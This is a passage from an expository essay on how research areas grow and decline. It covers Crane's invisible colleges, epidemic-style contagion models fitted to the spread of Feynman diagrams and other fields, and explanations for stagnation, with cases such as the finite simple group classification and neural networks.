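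Linear growth is also a poor sign that an area has no invisible college. Between 30 and 70 per cent of its ceiling, a logistic curve differs from a straight line by no more than half a per cent of the ceiling. So an area that fits Crane's model perfectly would look linear through the middle of its growth, when its college should be strongest.

Harvey objects that the argument becomes circular if colleges are held to be necessary for rapid growth and rapid growth is then taken as proof that a college exists. Someone who finds a fast-growing area without a core can always suppose that the core exists but has not been found. The model needs a prediction that could fail, for instance that the core will form before growth speeds up.

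The choice of areas is also a problem. Chubin quotes the sociologist David Edge, who suspected that by the time anyone studies a specialty "it may have done its best work". Areas that never grew are unlikely to have bibliographies for sociologists to use, but they are the ones that would show whether a striking idea and a close group of productive researchers are enough to produce growth, or whether many such groups form and their areas never grow.

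Hagstrom also complained that Crane presented "almost nothing about the intellectual content or the personalities" in either area. The omission matters because an area's intellectual content could explain its growth. In 1963, for example, Walter Feit and John Thompson published a 255-page proof that all finite groups with an odd number of elements belong to one well-understood family. Someone who took up the subject in 1965 may have done so because they knew one of its leaders, or because they had read the proof and seen what else its methods could do. Chubin found that only about a dozen of the 181 sources in Crane's bibliography dealt with how social life shapes the content of knowledge.

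### What Crane could reply

Crane explained in 1989 that she wanted a very general model because scientific fields vary so much. This partly answers the complaint about content. She found a productive core in both a practical branch of sociology and pure algebra, so the core is unlikely to be peculiar to one subject. A model specific to farm surveys could not have shown this. Her reply supports the claim that research areas have similar social structures, but it leaves open whether the structure or the ideas made them grow.

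Crane could also point out that her finding about the core does not depend on the logistic curve. Even if Hagstrom was right that straight lines fitted her graphs just as well, the high producers still connected the other authors. The surveys also contain some information about timing, despite their single date, because a supervisor normally knows a student before the student publishes, and co-authored papers have dates. With enough of these ties, one could work out whether the network formed before or after the growth, at least for the people who replied.

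Later researchers have used co-authorship to track research areas over time. *Linking Behavior in the PER Coauthorship Network* (2016) examines physics education research, the study of how people learn physics. As that community grew, its members collaborated more and a cohesive core emerged. This matches the first two stages of Crane's table, but in this account the core resulted from the growth, while in Crane's theory the core helps produce it.

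*Complete trails of co-authorship network evolution* (2010) examines research on complex networks, a growing field in which about 6,800 people produced more than 5,000 papers in ten years. Most of these authors came to belong to one large connected cluster, which the paper likens to an invisible college. In two declining fields of physics, the study of how rough surfaces grow and of systems that organize themselves into a critical state, the large cluster disappeared once the analysis dropped old links. This fits Crane's last stage, but dropping old links will break up any network whose members publish less, even if they still talk every week. The cluster in the growing field also kept changing, so its leading ideas could change too. It seems less stable than Crane's group of rural sociologists, whose eight most productive authors had all stayed.

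Research on steel structures is a counterexample to Crane's prediction that a growing area will draw its groups together. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Scientific Collaboration Networks* (2011) followed the field for forty years and found that as the number of researchers grew, the network broke into more separate pieces and the average distance between researchers increased. The density of ties also fell, but this can happen simply because a network grows. If everyone has three collaborators, 3 per cent of possible ties exist among 100 people and only 0.3 per cent among 1,000. The growing number of separate pieces is stronger evidence against her model. However, collaboration between countries became denser over the same period, and a few researchers remained much closer to everyone else than the rest. The engineers may also have exchanged news at conferences without writing papers together.

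## Contagion models of the spread of scientific ideas

Crane suggested that research areas follow a logistic curve because ideas spread through personal influence. A contagion model puts this suggestion into equations. In the model, an idea passes from people who have adopted it to people who have not, much as a disease passes from the sick to the healthy.

In the simplest case, which Vitanov and Ausloos call the word-of-mouth model, K people could adopt an idea and N of them already have. Each adopter wins over a fraction b of the others every year, so

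dN/dt = bN(K − N)

This is the logistic equation with r = bK, so contact between people is enough to produce an S-shaped curve. Suppose 10 of 1,000 chemists use a new method and b is 0.0005 per year. At first, each user converts someone about every two years. Once half of the chemists use the method, half of the people a user talks to already know it, so each user converts someone only every four years.

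### Forgetting, learning, recruiting and objecting

Nobody in this model loses interest, needs time to learn, arrives late or objects. Epidemiologists have ways of adding each of these.

They usually begin with recovery. The SIR model has three groups: S people who have not adopted the idea (the susceptible), I who are using it (the infected) and R who have stopped (the recovered). If P is the total number of people, then

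dS/dt = −βSI/P

dI/dt = βSI/P − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of people an adopter would convert in a year if nobody else had the idea yet, and γ is the share of adopters who give up the idea each year. An adopter stays active for 1/γ years on average, so in a population that is new to the idea, an adopter converts an average of β/γ people, which is the basic reproductive number, R0. If adopters convert one person every two years and stay active for 20 years, R0 is 10.

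An idea spreads only if R0 is above 1. If it does spread, the number of active users rises and then falls instead of levelling off, and the idea can fade before everyone has adopted it. With an R0 of 2, about 20 per cent of people never adopt it.

Apprenticeship adds a fourth group, people who have met the idea but cannot yet use or teach it. Their training slows the spread without reducing R0, as long as they all finish. Suppose β is 1 per year and γ is 0.1 per year, so R0 is 10. At first, the number of users doubles about every nine months without training, and about every 19 months if training takes two years on average.

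Recruitment adds new people, such as graduate students, to the pool of possible adopters, and it can remove the ceiling on their number. Once the original pool has run out, the number of new adopters each year roughly matches the number of recruits. If the number of recruits is the same every year, the cumulative number of adopters then rises in a straight line. So even if Hagstrom was right about the straight lines in Crane's graphs, contagion could have produced them.

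Sceptics have the same effect as vaccination, because anyone they persuade is no longer available to the adopters. If each side recruits only from the undecided, the side that recruits faster eventually replaces the other as old members retire. If adopters recruit 10 per cent faster, this takes about 11 generations.

### Goffman and the mast cells

In *Nature* in 1964, William Goffman, a mathematician at Western Reserve University, and Vaun Newill of its medical school proposed comparing the spread of ideas to an epidemic. *Remembering William Goffman* (Harmon, 2008) describes how they applied the comparison to the major religions and to the ideas of Newton, Darwin and Freud. They also allowed for people who pass on an idea without accepting it, much as the cook known as Typhoid Mary spread typhoid without falling ill.

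In Goffman and Newill's model, papers can also carry the infection, as mosquitoes carry malaria. A scientist catches an idea from a paper and, after a delay, writes another paper that infects someone else. Ideas can spread this way without contact between scientists, so an area's growth can fit a contagion model even if its members don't form an invisible college.

Later that year, the statisticians Daryl Daley and David Kendall replied in the same journal with *Epidemics and Rumours* (Daley and Kendall, 1964), which warned that a model of spreading news may behave differently from an epidemic model, depending on why people stop passing the news on. In their work on rumours, spreaders may stop when they meet someone who already knows the story. Hardly anyone knows it at the start, so a rumour can get going however readily people would drop it later, whereas a disease dies out at once if people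 recover from it too quickly. A model of how scientific ideas spread therefore needs to specify whether researchers leave a subject because they are tired of it or because everyone around them already knows it.

In 1966 Goffman applied the contagion model to research on mast cells, the immune cells behind many allergic reactions. He used Hans Selye's complete bibliography of the field, which ran from the discovery of the cells in 1877 to 1963, and counted each author as infected until a year after their last paper on the subject. Publications were few and sporadic until the Second World War and then reached epidemic proportions, and Goffman projected that the growth would continue well into the future. But medical research as a whole was also expanding after the war, and a bibliography does not show which authors took up the subject because of others.

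William Goffman's 1971 study of symbolic logic found peaks of activity 25 years apart, in 1907, 1932 and 1957. According to Harmon, its data came from bibliographies dated 1936 and 1938, which cannot have recorded the 1957 peak. That leaves two peaks, which are weak evidence of a regular cycle.

### How Feynman diagrams spread

Feynman diagrams are line drawings that help physicists organize long calculations about how particles interact. Richard Feynman presented them in the spring of 1948 to a private meeting of 28 theorists, who could not follow him. *Physics and Feynman's Diagrams* (Kaiser, 2005) traces how the diagrams spread anyway. Freeman Dyson, a young physicist who had spent months talking with Feynman, worked out rules for using them and taught these to the other young theorists at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. That autumn they shared one office because their building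 was unfinished. They soon found jobs elsewhere and trained their own students.

From 1949 to 1954, 114 authors used Feynman diagrams in *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. All but two had learned them from Feynman or Dyson's circle. More than 80 per cent were still students or postdocs when they started using the diagrams, and most older physicists never learned the technique. Although instructions had been in print since 1949, whole departments that had no contact with the Princeton group did not use the diagrams. A student at the University of Pennsylvania was advised to choose another thesis topic or leave, because nobody there could teach him.

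In *The power of a good idea* (2006), Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias, Kaiser and colleagues fitted contagion models to the spread of Feynman diagrams in the USA, Japan and the Soviet Union. They went through each country's main physics journal page by page and counted the authors who used or discussed the diagrams. A citation search would have been misleading, because early authors often cited Feynman or Dyson without using the diagrams, and later ones used them without citing either. The counts cover 1949 to 1954 for the USA and Japan and 1952 to 1959 for the Soviet Union, where the diagrams arrived later. Growth had not begun to level off in any of the three countries by the end of these periods.

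They compared the SIR model with one that had apprenticeship but no recovery (SEI) and one that had both apprenticeship and sceptics (SEIZ). All three included recruits, and people who left physics. The SEIZ model also let further contact with users speed up an apprentice's progress. In this table, the error is the average number of authors by which the best curve missed each data point:

| | SIR | SEI | SEIZ |
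|---|---|---|---|
| USA, error | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| USA, mean R0 | 6.8 | 23.2 | 15.0 |
| Japan, error | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Japan, mean R0 | 16.9 | 105.4 | 65.2 |
| USSR, error | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| USSR, mean R0 | 6.1 | 55.9 | 25.1 |

The SEIZ model, which includes a class of sceptics, fitted best, though its advantage was clear only for the USA. Some physicists were in fact sceptical of Feynman diagrams. Julian Schwinger, who had a rival method, later remarked disapprovingly that the diagrams had brought "computation to the masses". In Moscow, Lev Landau kept them out of his seminar and told an interested student that chasing such fashions was immoral.

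These values are very high compared with the usual estimates of R0 for measles, one of the most contagious diseases, which are 12 to 18. They are high mainly because the idea has a long life. In the best American fit, an adopter converts only about one person every two years but continues for 40 years.

Japan had the highest R0 in all three models, so this comparison is the most secure. Japanese particle theorists had founded a group with a newsletter in 1948. The country's universities expanded tenfold from 1949, so young physicists moved to new posts and took the diagrams with them. The Cold War had cut off informal contact between Soviet and American physicists months before the diagrams appeared. Soviet physicists took them up at a comparable pace only after long visits between the two countries resumed in 1955.

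### Twelve numbers for one curve

The size of R0 is much less certain than the ranking. For the Soviet Union, the estimates differ ninefold between models that fit almost equally well. Bettencourt and colleagues also capped the average time a person uses the diagrams at 40 years in advance, and R0 depends on this cap. The best American fit was exactly at the cap. With a cap of 20 years and the other fitted values unchanged, the American R0 would have been about 9 instead of 18. Six years of data can't show whether people will still be using a technique decades later, and by 1953 Feynman and Dyson had both moved on to other problems.

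The SIR and SEI models each have seven adjustable parameters, and the SEIZ model has twelve. The SEIZ model includes the SEI model as a special case, so with the same limits it should never fit worse. Besides the length of use, three other SEIZ parameters for the USA ended up almost at the edge of their permitted ranges, which suggests that the best fit may lie outside those ranges. Slides for a talk on this work, by Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, quote John von Neumann's joke that he could fit an elephant with four parameters. The joke comes from Dyson's account of his 1953 meeting with Enrico Fermi.

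The SEIZ model also fitted the data about as well with solutions in which the sceptics eventually won. Bettencourt and colleagues excluded those solutions because they knew that physicists had adopted Feynman diagrams. A physicist fitting the model in 1954 would not have known which solutions to exclude.

The best evidence for contagion in this case is therefore Kaiser's history, which documents personal contact directly by using letters, lecture notes, preprints and interviews to reconstruct who learned from whom. The equations add estimates of speed and scale, but they assume that every physicist is equally likely to meet every other. They cannot be used to tell whether a few teachers had many pupils each or many teachers had a few, and the idea of a core depends on that difference. In Kaiser's account, a small group from one institute did most of the teaching.

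Contagion models also assume that adopters pass on the same idea they received. Herfeld and Doehne's *Diffusion of Scientific Innovations* argues that researchers must develop and translate a new idea before they can apply it to problems in their own field. Physicists adapted Feynman diagrams in this way. More than half of the *Physical Review* articles that used the diagrams applied them to nuclear physics, where the forces are so strong that the original method of calculation broke down, and Feynman warned Fermi not to believe the results. Students at Cornell, Columbia and Rochester learned to draw the diagrams in different ways.

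### Six fields and one model

*Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues, 2008) next applied a single model, with recovery, apprenticeship and recruitment but no sceptics, to six newer fields. It identified researchers in each field through keyword and citation searches, which had been too unreliable for the study of Feynman diagrams. Such searches are less risky for a subject such as prions, which researchers can hardly discuss without using the word.

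Two of the fields, cosmic strings and cosmological inflation, offered rival explanations for how matter came to clump into galaxies. Cosmic strings are hypothetical threads of concentrated energy left over from the early universe, and inflation is the theory that the universe expanded enormously in its first moments. Theorists considered both explanations possible until the late 1990s. About 15 per cent of the authors in either field had also published in the other, but the number of authors on cosmic strings followed an S-curve, while the number on inflation rose almost in a straight line for more than 20 years.

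The same model fitted research on both cosmic strings and inflation, with different parameter values. For cosmic strings, it gave about 159 recruits a year, with authors staying active for only seven months on average. For inflation, the whole population grew by 7 per cent a year. Measurements of radiation left over from the early universe had come to favour inflation, which probably explains why its author numbers began to rise while fewer new authors took up cosmic strings. The model represents such evidence only through its effect on the number of people who join.

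The fit for inflation hardly depends on the contact rate, so its R0 of 64, the highest of the six, is not a reliable measure of how contagious the idea was. These are the main results:

| Field | R0 | Average years active | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 64 | 4.8 | 1.28 |
| Cosmic strings | 2.6 | 0.6 | 1.13 |
| Prions and scrapie | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.78 |
| H5N1 influenza (bird flu) | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.87 |
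| Carbon nanotubes | 9.7 | 10 | 1.32 |
| Quantum computing | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.37 |

Bettencourt and colleagues again attributed the high values of R0 mostly to authors staying active for a long time. Their figures support this only for carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon. Authors working on cosmic strings and quantum computing stayed active for less than a year, and those fields grew because their contact rates were high.

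The last column describes how the number of new papers in a year depends on the number of new authors:

new papers = C × (new authors)^α

C is a constant for each field and α is the scaling exponent. If α is 1, doubling the number of new authors doubles the number of new papers. In carbon nanotube research, where α is 1.32, it produces 2.5 times as many new papers. In research on prions, the misfolded proteins behind scrapie and mad cow disease, α is 0.78 and it produces only 1.7 times as many. In quantum computing, α was 1 until the mid-1990s, then rose to 1.37 after new algorithms and experiments showed that quantum computers could be useful.

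Bettencourt and colleagues read an exponent above 1 as a sign of vitality and an exponent below 1 as typical of a dying subject. Bird flu doesn't fit this reading well, since its exponent was 0.87 while the field was growing fast with no sign of a ceiling. If medical papers had longer author lists as the field grew, the number of papers per author would fall even in a thriving subject.

An exponent above 1 can also arise without anyone becoming more productive. Suppose that 10 new authors join in the first year, 20 in the second and 30 in the third, and that all of them stay and write one paper a year. Together they write 10 papers in the first year, 30 in the second and 60 in the third. From the second year to the third, the number of new authors grows by half but the number of papers doubles, because the earlier authors are still writing.

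### Growth without contact

Bettencourt and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not show whether a field grew by recruiting newcomers or by converting a large existing pool of people. Nobody counts the people who could take up an idea but have not, so the size of this pool is a fitted parameter. For the American users of Feynman diagrams in 1949, the average estimate was 96 people in one model and 399 in another. The estimated initial pool was 930 people for inflation and only 14 for cosmic strings, although both fields drew on theorists interested in the early universe.

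Unlike people who catch a disease, researchers also choose which ideas to take up. They go to workshops and take postdoctoral posts to learn a promising technique, so a high contact rate may be a result of the idea's appeal. In *Model 13*, an online tutorial on social contagion, the contagion curve is almost identical to the curve from a model in which people pick the option they prefer. The shape of a growth curve therefore can't show whether researchers adopted an idea through contact or because they judged it to be good.

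News and money can reach everyone at once. In what Vitanov and Ausloos call the broadcasting model, an outside source converts a fixed share a of the remaining people each year:

dN/dt = a(K − N)

Growth is then fastest at the start, so the curve is not S-shaped. But the source can grow stronger over time, as when an outbreak of disease spreads and governments spend more on research. Suppose that 1,000 virologists could take up a subject and that the strength of the source, a, starts at zero and rises by 0.05 every year. About 95 of them work on the subject after two years, 465 after five and 918 after ten. This growth follows an S-shaped curve, although none of the virologists has influenced another.

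Research on bird flu may have grown partly in this way, since it began in earnest after the first human cases, in Hong Kong in 1997. Bettencourt and colleagues suspected that funding and media attention had raised the exponents for research on nanotubes and quantum computing. Their model predicted that quantum computing would begin to level off within five to ten years, but it could not include the later heavy spending by governments and companies.

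Information about where and when people adopt an idea can distinguish the two explanations. If news or funding drives growth, researchers in similar positions should take up a subject at about the same time, whoever their colleagues are. If contagion drives it, the colleagues and students of existing users should take it up first, and isolated departments should do so late or never. Kaiser found the second pattern for Feynman diagrams. The 2008 study has no comparable evidence for its six fields.

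In *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (2009), Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur mapped co-authorship in eight fields and found that small separate groups usually joined into one large network as a field matured. The exception was research on cold fusion, the disputed claim that nuclear fusion can happen at room temperature. It produced hundreds of papers but never formed such a network.

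### How talk produces agreement

In *Communication Norms and the Collective Cognitive Performance of 'Invisible Colleges'*, the economist Paul David (1997) asks how a college comes to agree on whether a result is reliable. He models the college as a chain of small overlapping networks, in which each researcher hears only from a few close colleagues. This is closer to Crane's account than a model in which everyone mixes with everyone.

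From time to time, each researcher in the model asks these colleagues what they think. If they all agree, the researcher adopts their view. If they are split two to one, the researcher sides with the majority two times out of three, which has the same effect as copying one colleague at random. David argues that this can be a sensible way to protect a reputation, because a researcher may lose more by dissenting when the group is right than they would gain by dissenting when it is wrong.

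If the membership is fixed and the network is compact enough, the college always ends in complete agreement, and the chance that it settles on a given opinion equals the share of members who held that opinion at the start. If 30 of 100 researchers initially trust a result, there is a 30 per cent chance that all 100 will come to trust it, whether or not it is true. David relies on experiments to correct false conclusions over time. He supposes that observations will keep contradicting a false belief and that some of the resulting doubts will spread.

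David offers no data on any real college, and the researchers in his model copy one another far more readily than most scientists would say they do. The model is still useful because it shows when agreement fails. In a more loosely connected network, dissenters in a cluster can support one another against the majority, and David suggests that research areas may split into smaller ones partly to restore agreement. Agreement is also no longer certain if newcomers bring their own opinions faster than members copy one another, so a fast-growing area may be slow to settle its disputes.

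## Why research areas plateau and decline

Contagion models can reproduce the levelling off and decline of a research area, but they do not explain why people drop an idea. Sociologists, historians and economists have proposed several reasons, and more than one may apply to the same area. These reasons apply only if the area has actually declined, not if only its share of all papers has fallen.

### The problems run out

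Gerald Holton, a physicist and historian of science, argued in 1962 that a research area has a limited number of interesting ideas and that the first people to arrive take the best ones. Crane built the same idea into the last two stages of her model. The British sociologist Michael Mulkay focused more on how researchers move to a neighbouring subject and open a new area there when results get harder to find and earn less recognition, so that science grows by branching.

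Suppose that an area has 100 worthwhile problems and that researchers choose among them without knowing which ones others have solved. At first every attempt is on an open problem. Once they have solved 50, a new result takes two attempts on average, and once they have solved 90 it takes ten. The shrinking share of open problems slows growth as the bracketed term in the logistic equation does, so running out of problems can flatten the curve even if there are plenty of recruits. Real researchers read the literature and avoid repeating solved problems, but the problems left are probably the hard ones, which slows progress in much the same way.

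If research areas decline because they run out of problems, results per researcher should fall before people leave. But nobody can count the unsolved problems in an area, and a new instrument or method can create more, so an area that looks exhausted may only lack a tool.

In Kuhn's account, a research area declines when its framework fails. In the early 1920s, for example, physicists using Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus in fixed orbits, could not get the right answers for helium, which has only two electrons. Quantum mechanics replaced the model in 1925 and 1926, and many of the same people worked on both. Reports of failures and competing repairs should therefore pile up before the decline, though many of the area's researchers may carry on under the new framework. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin,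 2019) notes that tests have given little support to the idea, common among Kuhn's readers, that established scientists accept revolutionary theories later than novices do.

### Why rural sociologists stopped studying farmers

The rural sociologists Crane studied seem to have exhausted their area, since they introduced fewer new variables in the last ten years she covered. But Thomas Valente and Everett Rogers reviewed the area's history in 1995 and concluded that rural sociologists dropped diffusion research while it was still productive, and that the main change was the loss of outside support. American farms were already producing large surpluses, which weakened the case for paying sociologists to study how to get farmers to adopt higher-yielding methods.

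Research in other fields supports them. Studies of how new knowledge gets into use, in fields such as medicine and industry, grew vigorously from the mid-1960s to 2004, and Rogers and the diffusion approach dominated them in every decade. Diffusion research clearly still had problems to solve, though perhaps not many about farmers. Rogers was also the area's best-known figure and hardly a neutral judge of whether it had run out of problems.

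If a field declines because it loses funding, output should fall soon after the budget does, and fall most among the researchers who depended on that budget. In prion research, a loss of funding is hard to distinguish from a shortage of good problems. Public alarm over mad cow disease raised the field's profile in the 1990s, but Bettencourt and colleagues report that by the end of the decade, shortly after Stanley Prusiner won the 1997 Nobel Prize for discovering prions, it was underfunded and starting to slow. Either cause could explain the field's low scaling exponent, because a laboratory that is short of money writes fewer papers even when it has good problems to work on.

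### Areas without successors

Invariant theory, a flourishing branch of algebra in the nineteenth century, studied quantities that stay the same when one rewrites an expression in new variables. In ax² + bxy + cy², for instance, replacing x with x + 5y changes b and c but leaves b² − 4ac unchanged. According to the familiar story, David Hilbert ended the subject around 1890 by proving in general what others had been working out laboriously case by case.

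The sociologist Charles Fisher thought this explanation left out the mathematicians. *The Last Invariant Theorists* (Fisher 1967) compares the careers of specialists in invariant theory in Britain, America and Germany, some of whom lived for half a century or more after Hilbert's proof. Groups of mathematicians dispute whether a theory is unimportant or too laborious, and Fisher argued that the dispute ends, in effect, only when one of the groups disappears. A group survives by training students who go on to train others. Mathematicians have particular trouble with this because a professor's successor often works on something quite different, more so than in physics.

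Fisher also gave a counterexample to the idea that a research area dies when it loses its central goal. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that Hilbert's main aim in mathematical logic, to establish that mathematics is consistent and complete, was unattainable. Hilbert and others kept working on logic because it had many other questions to answer.

Students may avoid a subject because they rightly judge it unpromising, in which case the lack of successors is a symptom of decline rather than its cause. But invariant theory was not finished when Fisher published "The Death of a Mathematical Theory" in 1966. David Mumford's *Geometric Invariant Theory*, published a year earlier, gave it a large new role in geometry.

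A rival area can also draw students away, as cosmological inflation probably did from the study of cosmic strings. New authors would then become scarcer in one area as they multiplied in the other, while people already committed stayed where they were. The shift can be slow. Bettencourt and colleagues found that research on cosmic strings was still gaining hundreds of new authors and papers each year after the evidence had begun to favour inflation.

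### Finite groups after the classification

Crane's other area, the study of finite simple groups, ended in success. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as prime numbers are of whole numbers, and the area's central goal was to list them all and prove the list complete. In 1954 Richard Brauer, a leading group theorist, described the field as stagnant. A special year at Chicago in 1960–61 brought many of its members together, and over the next two decades they coauthored papers far more often than other mathematicians did. In 1971 Daniel Gorenstein proposed a 16-step plan for completing the classification, and he later announced that mathematicians had finished it in February 1981.

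By then more than 100 mathematicians had written between 300 and 500 articles on the classification. The historian Alma Steingart (2012), in *A Group Theory of Group Theory*, stresses how much they relied on meeting face to face. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, draw on her study to describe an in-group that shared preprints, techniques and new results and was hard for outsiders to join. So the college Crane had found in her survey, or one very like it, still existed ten years later. Completing the proof then removed the main reason for the college. Mathematicians wrote almost all the papers in the original proof between 1950 and the early 1980s, according to a passage quoted by EMS Magazine (2026).

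The proof of the classification of finite simple groups ran to perhaps 15,000 pages, which no single person had read in full. Some reviewers of long papers admitted in print that they had not followed every detail, and the community trusted the authors' reputations instead. Gorenstein's announcement that the proof was complete was premature, because it still had a serious gap that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004, with another thousand pages or more. When a colleague asked John Thompson, the most celebrated of the group theorists, to suppose that he could not enter heaven until he found a simple group missing from the list, Thompson thought he had no chance.

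Steingart feared that the proof could be "uninvented", a term she took from a study of nuclear weapons by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Much of what one needs to follow the argument, such as how the parts fit together and how to repair a small error, was never written down, and group theorists learned it from one another. If the last people who know these things die without passing them on, nobody will be able to use the published articles as a proof. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," Smith said in 2015. That year Scientific American described Inna Capdeboscq, then 44, as one of the few younger researchers to have studied the theorem in depth. The veterans had started writing a shorter second version of the proof in the early 1980s, and Habgood-Coote and Tanswell counted eight volumes out of a planned eleven.

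In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to rewrite the proof as 43.1 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the mistakes found in the literature were minor, but that 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, traces it to a false claim in a 1986 paper by John Walter. Axiom worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who helped write the second version of the proof, to fill the gap with a new theorem that built on ideas Solomon had published in 1976.

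So the list is complete, and Thompson need not worry. The repair also supports Steingart's concern, since it relied on a veteran who was still alive. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, provides an interactive map of the proof that may help newcomers navigate it. But reading the code at one line per second, day and night, would take nearly 500 days. The code confirms the theorem but doesn't teach the methods, which mathematicians still have to learn if they want to use them on new problems.

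Success can also end a research area by spreading its results so widely that they are no longer tied to a particular group of researchers. Mathematicians in other subjects now use the classification of finite simple groups without working on finite groups, much as physicists learn Feynman diagrams from textbooks. Papers in the area then become rarer while outsiders use its results more.

### Large fields and a fixed canon

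Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that a field can stagnate because it publishes too much. Readers with too many papers to follow rely on the famous ones and judge new work by how it relates to them. New ideas also appear so quickly that they compete for attention before any can gain a following.

"Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science" (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014, with 1.8 billion citations, across 241 subjects. It compared each subject's 50 most-cited papers from one year to the next, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the order is identical and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation rose from 0.25 in subjects publishing 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in those publishing 100,000. In electrical engineering, the top 1 per cent of papers took 8.6 per cent of citations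 when the subject published 10,000 papers a year and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000.

They also used a measure of disruption. A paper scores above zero if later papers tend to cite it without citing the work it was based on, as though it had replaced that work. The middle columns of this table are their estimates, and the last multiplies the third by the first:

| Papers a year | Share scoring above zero | Share among the most disruptive 5% of all papers | Number of these |
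|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

Highly disruptive papers become much rarer as a share of the total, but their number still rises about sevenfold. On these figures, large fields produce more disruptive papers than small ones, but less efficiently. Part of the fall in share may come from longer reference lists, because an author who cites more papers is more likely to cite both a new paper and its predecessors.

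In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider whether cause and effect could also run the other way. A small field might try various approaches until it settles on a fruitful canon, which then attracts enough people to make the field large. Chu and Evans found that size matters even after allowing for the passage of time, but they could not rule out other causes. They also concede that a stable canon need not mean stagnation. The most-cited paper in molecular biology dates from 1976 and has ranked first every year since 1982, yet few people would say the field has stagnated.

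This explanation concerns ideas, so it can hold while the number of papers and authors keeps rising. It also applies to subjects hundreds of times the size of Crane's areas. A group of 200 researchers could hardly publish so much that its own members missed new ideas, though outsiders might stop noticing them.

### Leaders who keep others away

Crane's high producers held their areas together. Azoulay and colleagues looked at whether such people also keep others out, by examining what happens when one of them dies. From 12,935 elite American life scientists, they identified the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. For each paper that a scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, they used an algorithm to find other papers on the same topic, and counted each set as a subfield. They then compared the 3,076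 subfields that had lost a star scientist with 31,142 similar ones whose star was still alive.

After a star scientist died, papers by their former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison group, and papers by non-collaborators rose by 8.6 per cent. The total rose by about 5 per cent, which is too little to distinguish reliably from no change. Within five years the non-collaborators had made up for all the lost papers. The number of their papers in the top 1 per cent for citations rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the bottom quarter hardly changed.

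Most of the people behind this increase had published little or nothing in the subfield before, so they were not the star's old competitors. They worked on its central topics but drew on literature from outside it, and mostly did not cite the star. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that the stars had deliberately blocked them, because only three of the 452 had recently sat on the NIH's grant panels and three more had edited journals. The effect was concentrated in subfields that lost a very prominent scientist, which suggests that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous figure.

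A close-knit college may be able to keep newcomers out of a subfield even without its leader. The number of newcomers grew about half as much in subfields whose members mostly wrote papers with one another, and did not grow where the leader's collaborators had sat on grant panels. The first difference could easily be due to chance, and the second is based on a small number of subfields.

The study is the best evidence that particular people matter to an area, because deaths, especially sudden ones, have little to do with the state of the science. Crane would have expected the fall among the star's collaborators. The arrival of outsiders is harder to explain with her theory, in which the core recruits newcomers and leaders bring in ideas from elsewhere.

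Azoulay and colleagues' study of subfields whose star scientists died is less useful for explaining decline. Output in both groups of subfields peaked about two years before the death, or before the matching date for stars who lived, and then fell. Part of that peak probably comes from the method, which builds each subfield around papers written just before that date. Newcomers only made the fall less steep. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields organized differently from the life sciences, such as pure mathematics.

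### A field that came back

The AI agents that checked the classification run on neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, attracted a great deal of interest and military money in the late 1950s. But in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable connections cannot learn some very simple rules, such as answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Each input must be strong enough to trigger a yes by itself, so the two together also trigger a yes when the answer should be no. By the mid-1970s, many researchers had given up on neural networks.

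Several of the explanations apply at once. The framework had a known failure, funders lost interest, and a rival approach drew recruits away, since most AI researchers preferred programs that followed explicit rules. Minsky and Papert's proof did not cover networks with more layers, but nobody had a good way to train those. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, a training method that worked, and many researchers joined the field. Interest fell again in the 1990s, when simpler methods did as well on many tasks. In 2012 a large network trained on graphics chips won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the field has grown enormously since.

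Koenraad Debackere and Michael Rappa surveyed neural network researchers around 1990 and asked why scientists choose a problem and persist with it. Those who persisted through the lean years kept the subject alive until the tools improved. Surveys of a field that has already recovered are much less useful for learning why others left and, like Crane's, they leave out the groups that failed.

A logistic curve fitted to neural network papers in 1975 would have put the ceiling far too low. The field still had problems to solve, but some of them required faster computers and larger datasets, which came mostly from outside the field. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post on Chu and Evans's paper, names deep learning, the modern form of neural networks, as an exception to their argument. New tools can still spread quickly through a large field if small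 laboratories can test them for themselves.

### Telling the explanations apart

The ratio of new papers to new authors can help explain why an area is declining, if one also knows who is leaving. Suppose an area publishes 200 papers a year and gains 50 new authors, a ratio of 4. If the problems are running out, the area might still gain 50 new authors in a later year but publish only 100 papers, and the ratio falls to 2. If students stop coming while the veterans carry on, it might publish 160 papers and gain 10 new authors, and the ratio rises to 16. Longer author lists lower the ratio and AI writing tools raise it, so it is better to compare an area with others of the same kind.

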